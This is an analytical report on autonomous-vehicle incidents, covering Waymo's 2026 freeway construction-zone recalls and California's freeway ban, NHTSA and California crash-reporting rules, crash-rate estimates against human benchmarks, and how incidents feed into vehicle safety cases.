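Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, who said at the launch that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different there. Waymo therefore knew about the general problem in advance. In the ISO 21448 grid, freeway roadworks were a known scenario, although the specific ways the software would fail may have been unknown.

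The first failures were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open freeway lane from a closed one and entered lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo car that month, told CBS News that it sped up when it reached a construction zone and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

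The April measures did not prevent the May failures. A list of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it doesn't help the car recognize a row of cones as the edge of the road. Both failures look the same to a worker standing in the lane, but they need different repairs. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups all 13 entries into one incident, which is reasonable for an index of events but obscures the two kinds of failure.

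Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Between 16 and 29 June it made a second, more extensive repair, installing software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the filing, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

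### Closed lanes in the autumn

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times from 1 October to 6 November, according to the summary of the new recall in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Three of the cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November.

Waymo narrowed its operations on 6 November so that its cars would meet fewer closures. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports that three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off lanes. According to Waymo, none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

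The autumn entries show that June's repair was incomplete, since it was supposed to keep cars out of places like these. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the frequency barely changed. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its fleet and freeway network may have grown by the autumn. If the cars drove four times as many freeway miles past roadworks in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by roughly 80%. Without the mileage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the repair failed entirely or partly worked.

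### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department found that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, although the order applied only in California. It had been offering freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on ordinary streets continued.

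The department also cited an event on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. A Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all lanes. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the officers were having debris cleared from the road. June's software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and there may have been none on Interstate 280.

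Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo must show the department it has corrected these failures before its cars can return to the state's freeways. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it gave no timetable. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

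Waymo filed its recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. The company was still working on the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### A police officer hidden by traffic

The other recall filed that day stems from a crash on 8 May 2026. One of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

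If this summary by AutoSpies is accurate, the software recognised the signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. In the Uber and Cruise crashes too, the system acted on what it could currently detect and gave too little weight to what it had detected seconds before. The companies used different software, so this looks like a general problem that other developers should test for.

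Waymo finished installing the repair on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break on Interstate 280. It is unclear from the reports whether the car in that incident already had it. Even if it did, a repair for hand signals at junctions might not help a car respond to patrol cars slowing a whole freeway. A human driver would obey the police in both cases without learning a separate rule for each.

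### Tesla's drivers as part of the remedy

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla deal mainly with driver assistance, so the driver is part of both the problem and any remedy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot feature might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The recall's software update added more prominent warnings and more checks that drivers were paying attention.

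NHTSA opened a query into that remedy in April 2024, citing crashes in updated cars and its own early tests of them. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Waymo doesn't have this problem because customers can't switch off safety settings in a robotaxi. But an attentive Tesla driver can prevent a crash even if the remedy is poor, while an empty Waymo car has no one inside to intervene.

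The two companies' defects also differ in how clearly they fit 7.3. In the Autopilot recall, a driver's inattention counts as something the manufacturer should have foreseen and designed for, much as it does in ISO 21448. An MIT coder would probably start with overreliance (5.1) and might add 7.3 for the weak driver monitoring. With Waymo's closed lanes there is no user to consider, so 7.3 is the obvious label.

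In October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, conditions like those in the controlled tests. In one of the crashes, a car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it properly. The investigation therefore concerns robustness, but also whether the system can detect when it is reaching its limits and warn the driver in time. Poor perception may be tolerable in a Level 2 system that warns the driver early, but not in one that keeps driving without warning.

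Other Tesla inquiries have followed. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions 58 incident reports that prompted an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the agency had opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi one day after its launch in Austin. NHTSA saw a reason to investigate, but that does not establish that the car has a defect.

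### Cruise's estimate of how often a crash would recur

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, about five weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The company changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after certain collisions instead of pulling over.

Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have such a crash between once every five weeks and about once a year. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten and came from a company that wanted to return to the road. Waymo's three filings from December 2025 to June 2026 contain no comparable figure.

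Cruise had already withdrawn its driverless cars from service, so its repair was never tested on public roads the way Waymo's repairs were.

### One weakness in every car

Waymo estimated in those three filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Every copy of a program has the same weakness, whereas the share in a mechanical recall is often much lower because only some parts come from a bad batch.

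Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, so one person misreading a ramp sign tells us little about whether the next will, but Waymo's cars failed in groups. Of the 24 entries into closed freeway areas in the two recalls, 18 apparently happened on just four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. If one robotaxi misreads a closure, every other one that reaches it can make the same mistake until somebody intervenes. An analyst should therefore not treat the 24 entries as independent trials, because a margin of error calculated that way would be too narrow.

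Shared software also spreads repairs quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days to correct the school-bus fault, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people. But the August release had spread the fault in the same way. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between mid-September and the first repair. A company needs to be confident in an update before installing it on its whole fleet at once, and it can limit the damage from a mistake by updating a few cars first.

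### What a narrower design domain buys

Waymo responded to floods and closed lanes by narrowing its operational design domain, which is usually the fastest way to make automated cars safer. Engineers may need months to develop software that can estimate the depth of water, but they can keep a car off a flood-prone road the same day. In the ISO 21448 grid, the scenario moves out of the hazardous area because the car no longer encounters it.

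The restriction makes the failure rarer but doesn't make the car more capable. If the car still ends up on a flooded road, perhaps because a storm arrived early, it will slow down and drive in, which is as dangerous as it was before.

A restriction also works only if somebody can tell in advance where it applies. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but closures move from night to night, and crews sometimes put cones where no schedule shows them. Waymo's first restriction in November was meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closures, but three cars drove into closed lanes three days later. Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which should prevent a repeat for as long as the restriction lasts.

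The broader rule has drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could change routes, trip lengths and prices. The rule also moves driving onto ordinary streets, where a trip from San Francisco to the airport passes more pedestrians and junctions, though at lower speeds. Whether passengers and other people are safer overall depends on crash rates on both kinds of road, which no recall filing compares.

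### What the filings leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and it was still blank in the amended construction-zone report of 2 July. This hardly matters for school buses, because Waymo explained the mechanism elsewhere on the form, but it matters a lot for construction zones. Waymo attributed those events to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognize the zone is a perception error, whereas giving other hazards too much priority is a planning error, because the car detects the roadworks and drives in anyway. Engineers at other companies and coders using the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme would need to know which one happened.

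In the first version of the construction-zone filing, which NHTSA received in June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. Waymo specified the changes two weeks later in the amendment. Readers who rely on news stories from the day of a recall may never see such details.

NHTSA can demand much more than the form contains. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, an explanation of the software's decisions, and the cause and failure mechanism. Failing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Answers to such requests would often be enough to tell a capability failure from a robustness failure, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential.

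The same request covered the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is missing from the recall filing, so the 12 citations could reflect a common failure or a very rare one. The closest public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means at least 2,000 a week, the cars had at least 14,000 encounters during the seven weeks in which they received the 12 citations, which works out to fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters.

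This is a very rough estimate. Peña made the statement in January 2026, after the repair, and did not define an encounter. If he counted moving buses, the failure rate at stopped buses would be much higher. Citations also exclude violations that nobody recorded. Waymo's Safety Board had figures for human drivers when it decided on the recall, but the filing includes neither those figures nor Waymo's own rate, so readers cannot repeat the comparison.

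## What mandatory crash reports and mileage show

Waymo's recall filings list failures but not how often its cars handled the same situations successfully. Calculating a failure rate requires a complete count of failures and a measure of how much driving produced them. Companies in the United States must report many automated-vehicle crashes to the federal government, and in California to the state as well. These records are much more complete than a collection of news stories, but the federal ones don't include mileage.

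### Who has to report to NHTSA

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order, which applies to the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators that it names. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers vehicles on public roads, including prototypes. A company must report a crash if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash meets one of these conditions:

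| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five days after the company learns of it | A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except that a tow-away alone doesn't count |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage probably above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | No report |

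Consumer Reports criticised the exemption for Level 2 cars that only needed towing, which the previous version of the order did not contain.

The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driving system shut off just before impact. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash in which a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign. Its driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier, because small rounding errors could make a diagnostic check falsely detect a mismatch in the car's position. Without the window, the company could have said that the system was off when the car crashed.

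A report does not mean the automated system was at fault. If a van runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $3,000 of damage, the robotaxi's operator must report it. The operator must also report a crash if somebody alleges that its car contributed, for example by braking so abruptly that two cars behind it collided. The duty begins when the operator hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it has not verified the account or disputes it.

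Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. These are probably the three most useful items on the form for applying category 7.3. NHTSA also publishes only the month of each crash, which makes it harder to look up the weather.

The reports on Level 2 cars are less complete than those on robotaxis. A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet, but a carmaker may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance feature was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one whose cars don't, because it learns of more of them. A ranking of Level 2 brands by number of reports would therefore partly reflect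 how much data their cars transmit.

### California's reports

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected reports of individual collisions and annual reports of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated system detects a failure and hands over control, or when safety requires the test driver to take over at once. The DMV's rules apply to Levels 3 to 5, so they do not cover ordinary driver assistance.

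Under the old rules, only companies with testing permits had to file these reports. Companies with a permit for commercial deployment voluntarily submitted crash data but not disengagements, according to the California State Assembly. The disengagement data therefore left out most of Waymo's driving. The company reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025, but it drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper.

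Disengagement rates were also hard to compare because, as The Robot Report notes, each company decided what counted as a disengagement. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the delivery-robot developer Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. A company could likewise improve its rate by testing on easier streets or telling its drivers to take over later.

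New regulations, which the state adopted on 28 April 2026 and is phasing in, abolish disengagement reports. Collision reports are now due under every type of permit, in the federal format, and companies would have to keep filing them even if NHTSA dropped its own requirement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists total miles travelled among the data that companies must supply. In place of disengagements, they must report:

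- System failures after which a test driver had to take over.
- Immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The company states how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway line, and whether several of its cars stopped at the same time.
- Hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second.

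In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise cars stopped when they lost their connection, and robotaxis stopped with cones on their bonnets. Both events would probably have produced immobilisation reports if people had to come and move the cars. At the time, the department learned of such events from social media and the news.

### Turning reports into a rate

The federal order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so anyone calculating a national crash rate has to estimate the mileage.

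*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how many crashes with injury or property damage occurred per million miles driven by Level 3 to 5 vehicles on US public roads in 2024 and 2025. The paper counts 537 incidents in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them involving property damage rather than injury.

The mileage estimates start with figures from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, which put total automated driving in the country at 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about 57 million miles for 2024. The association had no figure for the end of 2025, so the estimate for that year uses Waymo's announcements of 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026,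 which imply about 170 million by December. Scaling that up to the whole industry gives about 300 million, and subtracting the miles driven before 2025 leaves 187 million for the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported incidents | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Harm nearly doubled while the rate fell by about two fifths. Someone living near a robotaxi depot might well have seen more crashes in 2025, even though a passenger might have been safer on any given trip. Mengesha and colleagues call a pattern "mitigating" when exposure rises while harm per unit of exposure falls.

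The weakest step is the scaling from Waymo to the industry. Waymo drove about 49% of the association's total miles but accounted for 68% of the crash reports, and the team used the average of the two as its share of the mileage. But a share of crashes equals a share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which is part of what such a study should find out. Repeating the calculation with each figure alone shows how much depends on it:

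| Waymo's assumed share of all miles | Total by end of 2025 | Miles in 2025 | Incidents per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 347 million | 234 million | 4.4 |
| Average of the two, as published | About 300 million | 187 million | 5.4 |
| 68% | 250 million | 137 million | 7.5 |

The rate falls from its 2024 level in all three cases, by amounts ranging from about 20% to more than 50%. The rate would be unchanged only if the true mileage for 2025 were about 108 million, just over half the estimate.

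The team itself allowed for more error, assuming that each year's mileage could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and each crash count by a factor of 1.1. It then drew values at random from those ranges many times. The result was "mitigating" in 91% of draws and "escalating", with both exposure and the rate going up, in 2.1%. In the other 6.9%, the change was too small to classify. The 91% depends on the error factors, which are rough judgements.

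The random draws also don't account for a change in the reporting rule in the middle of the second year. From 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report a crash with damage below $1,000 if another vehicle hit theirs, and NHTSA stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are fairly robust because a steady bias affects both years equally and cancels out, but this change affected only the second year, so some of the fall in the rate must come from the narrower rule.

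The rule change is unlikely to account for the whole drop in the reported incident rate. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 incidents, 740 more than companies reported. If 60% of the year's driving came after the change, the new rule would have had to remove about 70% of the reports that companies would otherwise have filed in that period. The effect could still be sizeable, because light knocks from behind are a common kind of robotaxi crash.

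### Why the human rate depends on the definition

The 5.4 incidents per million miles for automated cars and the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million that Abraham and colleagues cited for human drivers measure different things, so they don't show that automated cars are more than twice as dangerous.

A collision between two cars is one crash in the national statistics, but both cars were in it. A fleet's record counts every crash that one of its cars was in, so the fair human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. People also don't tell the police about many minor crashes. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries go unreported. A rough calculation, assuming 1.8 vehicles per crash and half of all crashes unreported,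 gives:

| Human measure | Per million miles |
| --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes | 2.1 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.8 |
| Vehicles in all crashes, reported or not | 7.6 |

The automated figure of 5.4 is worse than the first two and better than the third. This makes property-damage crashes a poor basis for comparison, so researchers have moved to outcomes that are harder to overlook, such as injuries and deployed airbags.

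### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The researchers worked for Waymo, which supplied the mileage. The crash data came from the reports that Waymo files with NHTSA, so outsiders can check that part of the calculation.

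The study covers driving with no one at the wheel through January 2025. Its human benchmark uses crashes of similar vehicles on similar types of road in the same areas. The study sorts crashes into 11 types and counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

The largest reduction was at junctions, where crashes between vehicles that led to a reported injury were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Junction crashes between vehicles that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Across all crash types, crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, but the interval was wide (39% to 99%) because few such crashes had happened. The team found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse, though for the rarer types there may have been too little data to detect a difference.

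By February 2026 Waymo had announced 200 million miles of driving, and the study covers little more than a quarter of that total. The study also ends before the August 2025 software release that made cars drive past school buses, and before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so its results describe earlier software on easier roads.

### Disputes about the benchmark

Under-reporting matters less for injury crashes than for crashes that cause only minor damage. If police miss 32% of injury crashes, correcting for this multiplies human drivers' injury-crash rate by 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5. Without that correction, a 96% reduction relative to human drivers would become about 94%. The correction could change whether automated or human drivers have the lower rate only if the two rates were already close.

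Robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare under the same conditions. Robotaxis began in places with mild weather, and a company can keep its cars off the road in a storm, when many people still have to drive. A benchmark that matches the city and the type of road may not match the weather or the time of day. The human average also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. That average is the right comparison for estimating how total injuries would change if robotaxis replaced average driving, but not for deciding whether a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

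In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, accounted for driving conditions by matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. They compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

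Those ratios may mislead, because the study had crash records but not the miles driven in each condition. If test fleets did an unusually large share of their driving at dusk, a large share of their crashes would happen then too. The data also mix Level 2 cars with driverless ones and predate most of Waymo's mileage. Still, low light is a plausible weakness for cameras, and an average over the whole day could hide it.

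An analysis in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, cited by the California State Assembly, found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies often blame the driver behind, who is usually legally at fault, but a car that brakes hard for no good reason makes such crashes more likely. NHTSA investigated Cruise over this kind of braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. An analyst who excludes every crash in which a robotaxi was hit from behind will miss this weakness, but including them all counts crashes against the robotaxi even when it stopped properly for a pedestrian and the other driver wasn't paying attention. California's new reports of hard braking, which include the object that triggered each event, should help analysts distinguish unnecessary braking from proper stops.

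Liability insurance claims offer another way to account for fault, since each one alleges that the insured vehicle was responsible. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re produced the study together, so it uses outside data but isn't independent of Waymo.

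All of these results concern Waymo or a mixture of fleets. They say nothing about a new operator with different sensors and software.

### What caused the disengagements and crashes

A low crash rate doesn't explain the crashes that still happen. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to find their causes in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, using reports that companies filed in California between 2014 and 2017. The reports covered 144 vehicles, about 1.1 million autonomous miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, or about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 27,000 miles.

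The team used software to find key phrases in the companies' descriptions and match them to types of fault. It traced 64% of disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the system, which perceive the surroundings and decide what to do. The rest included ordinary hardware and software faults. Most of the 64% would be functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448, while much of the remainder would be malfunctions under ISO 26262.

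The figure is historical and describes prototypes that needed human help every few hundred miles. It also depends on what each company chose to report and how it worded its reports. Disengagements also differ from crashes. Test drivers take over mostly when they can see trouble coming, so faults that give no warning may be much rarer among disengagements than among accidents.

Crash reports don't provide a modern equivalent. NHTSA's form records what the car was doing, what it hit and how severe the crash was, but it has no entry for a technical cause, and the company may withhold the narrative that might suggest one. The 58% figure for rear-end collisions shows how the vehicles collided, but not whether perception, planning or the other driver was responsible. Now that disengagement reports are gone, researchers can't repeat the 2018 study on new California data. The system failure reports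 that replace them may cover fewer cases, because a planner that makes a bad choice while working normally hasn't obviously failed.

Language models could read the narratives that companies do publish, but somebody would have to check the results. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and three people judge whether records of automated-vehicle injuries from the AI Incident Database described the harm in question. The people agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.80), but the model's agreement with them was only 0.51, and working out why a car crashed is harder than judging whether a record describes a given harm.

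### How many miles it takes to say something about deaths

Injury crashes are common enough to compare after tens of millions of miles, but deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes many more miles. Philip Koopman, who analyzed the Cruise dragging, has long argued that good results on minor crashes don't establish a low death rate.

The arithmetic is simple if deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then:

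chance of no deaths = e^(−*rn*)

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives:

95% upper limit = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States, and the rate has since been falling. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is below 1.20, a fleet would need 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles, without a single death. Kalra and Paddock (2016) got 275 million in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, because they used the slightly lower rate of the time. Every death raises the requirement:

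| Deaths so far | Upper limit | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 525 million |

Even if Waymo had no deaths in its 200 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. For the whole industry, the California State Assembly counts two deaths in crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021. Over the roughly 300 million miles that Mengesha and colleagues estimated, that is 0.67 per 100 million, with an upper limit of 2.1. The true limit is somewhat lower because the mileage stops at the end of 2025 while the deaths run into 2026. The record so far is consistent with a fleet anywhere from much safer than average to somewhat less safe.

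The two deaths include any that another driver caused, and the national rate covers rural highways and motorcycles as well as city streets, so a matched comparison could change either number. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same over all the miles. Waymo went from 100 million to 200 million miles in about seven months. At that pace, another 250 million would take about a year and a half, and Waymo would change its software many times during that period.

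### A good average and a bad exception

The federal order applies only when a vehicle hits something or contributes to another's impact, so a car can drive past a stopped school bus, as some of Waymo's did, or get in an ambulance's way without adding to its company's crash rate. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights.

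California has begun to collect records of some of these events. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

Even a failure that causes crashes can be hard to see in an average crash rate. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, a reduction of 80%. A new fault then causes one extra injury crash every 10 million miles, always involving children near school buses. The fleet's rate rises to 0.9 and the reduction shrinks to 77.5%, a change nobody would notice in a year's data. The fleet would still be far safer than human drivers overall, but it would have a serious defect. The safety case would have to address whether the better average justifies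 keeping the fleet on the road.

The rate of a specific failure should be measured against the number of situations in which it could occur, and evidence that the rate is low can be easier to collect this way. To show that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. A remark by Waymo's safety chief about "thousands" might suggest that its cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week. If so, Waymo could collect that evidence in 15 school weeks, provided that it counted every encounter and let someone outside the company check the count.

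## How incidents enter the safety case for a vehicle

A company has to decide whether a driverless car is safe enough for the road long before the car has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to compare death rates. It has to decide again whenever it changes the software or something goes wrong. Developers and regulators increasingly organise these decisions around a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An incident enters the safety case as evidence against one of its claims.

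### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the car that somebody could show to be false. The evidence is test results, driving records and similar material, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers split a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", into narrower ones until they can test each one.

An invented safety case might include the claim that a robotaxi illegally passes at most 1 in every 10,000 stopped school buses it meets. The developer could argue that the car will stay within this limit as long as four narrower claims hold:

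| Narrower claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The car detects stopped school buses and their signals | Rates of missed and falsely detected buses in different light and weather |
| The planner keeps the car waiting until the signals end | Track tests and simulations, including ones with impatient traffic behind |
| Remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly | Audits of past answers |
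| The current software behaves as the tested version did | Release records and the results of repeated tests |

The evidence for detection follows UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for automated vehicles. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the draft it examined requires a developer who claims that perception works acceptably to give at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that aren't there), while other measures are optional.

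Splitting a safety claim into parts helps a company see which part an incident undermines. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses in autumn 2025, they had detected the buses, but an update had changed how the planner treated them. Collecting more pictures of buses would have strengthened the evidence for detection without fixing the fault. In January 2026, the error came instead from a remote assistant, who gave a wrong answer.

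UL 4600 leaves developers a lot of freedom. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as goal-based and explicitly non-prescriptive about the design process. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk, and leaves the safety case to define what is acceptable. Whoever writes the safety case therefore decides how safe the car has to be. Some freedom is necessary, because a campus shuttle and a motorway truck pose different dangers, but a company could also use it to set itself an easy target.

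The standard limits this freedom with long lists of topics for the author to consider, including unusual features of the operational design domain (ODD). It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards. A hazard that causes one injury in 100 million miles may look acceptable by itself, but a hundred such hazards would cause one injury every million miles.

### From an incident to a repair

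Suppose a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus in the rain at dusk, and nobody is hurt. The company has to find out what happened, fix the problem and correct the safety case.

The company may not notice an incident. If its car never recognised a bus's signals, the car's logs will show an ordinary drive, and the company will depend on the bus driver or the bus's camera to learn what happened. Other AI developers have the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which mature high-risk industries use to find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

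Once the company knows about an incident, it has to save the sensor recordings before the car overwrites them, along with the software version, the map version and any messages to remote assistants. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping organisational records, such as design changes, documented safeguards and approvals. For the robotaxi, these records might show whether anybody considered school buses before approving the latest update. Keeping more data reduces privacy, since the recordings also show passers-by.

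The company can then classify the incident, and the classification determines what its engineers do next:

| Classification | Possible explanation | Analysis | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | A loose connector interrupted the camera feed | Find the failed part and others like it (ISO 26262) | Replace the parts, and make the car stop safely if the feed fails |
| Functional insufficiency | Spray on the lens broke up the flashing pattern the software looks for | Vary the scene until the failure disappears (ISO 21448) | Restrict the ODD, then change the software or sensors |
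| Misuse | A passenger pressed a "continue" button without understanding it | Study what passengers think the button does (ISO 21448) | Redesign or remove the button |
| Attack | Somebody dazzled the camera with a laser | Reconstruct the attack path and check which other cars it threatens (ISO/SAE 21434) | Make the car detect dazzling and respond safely, and involve the police |

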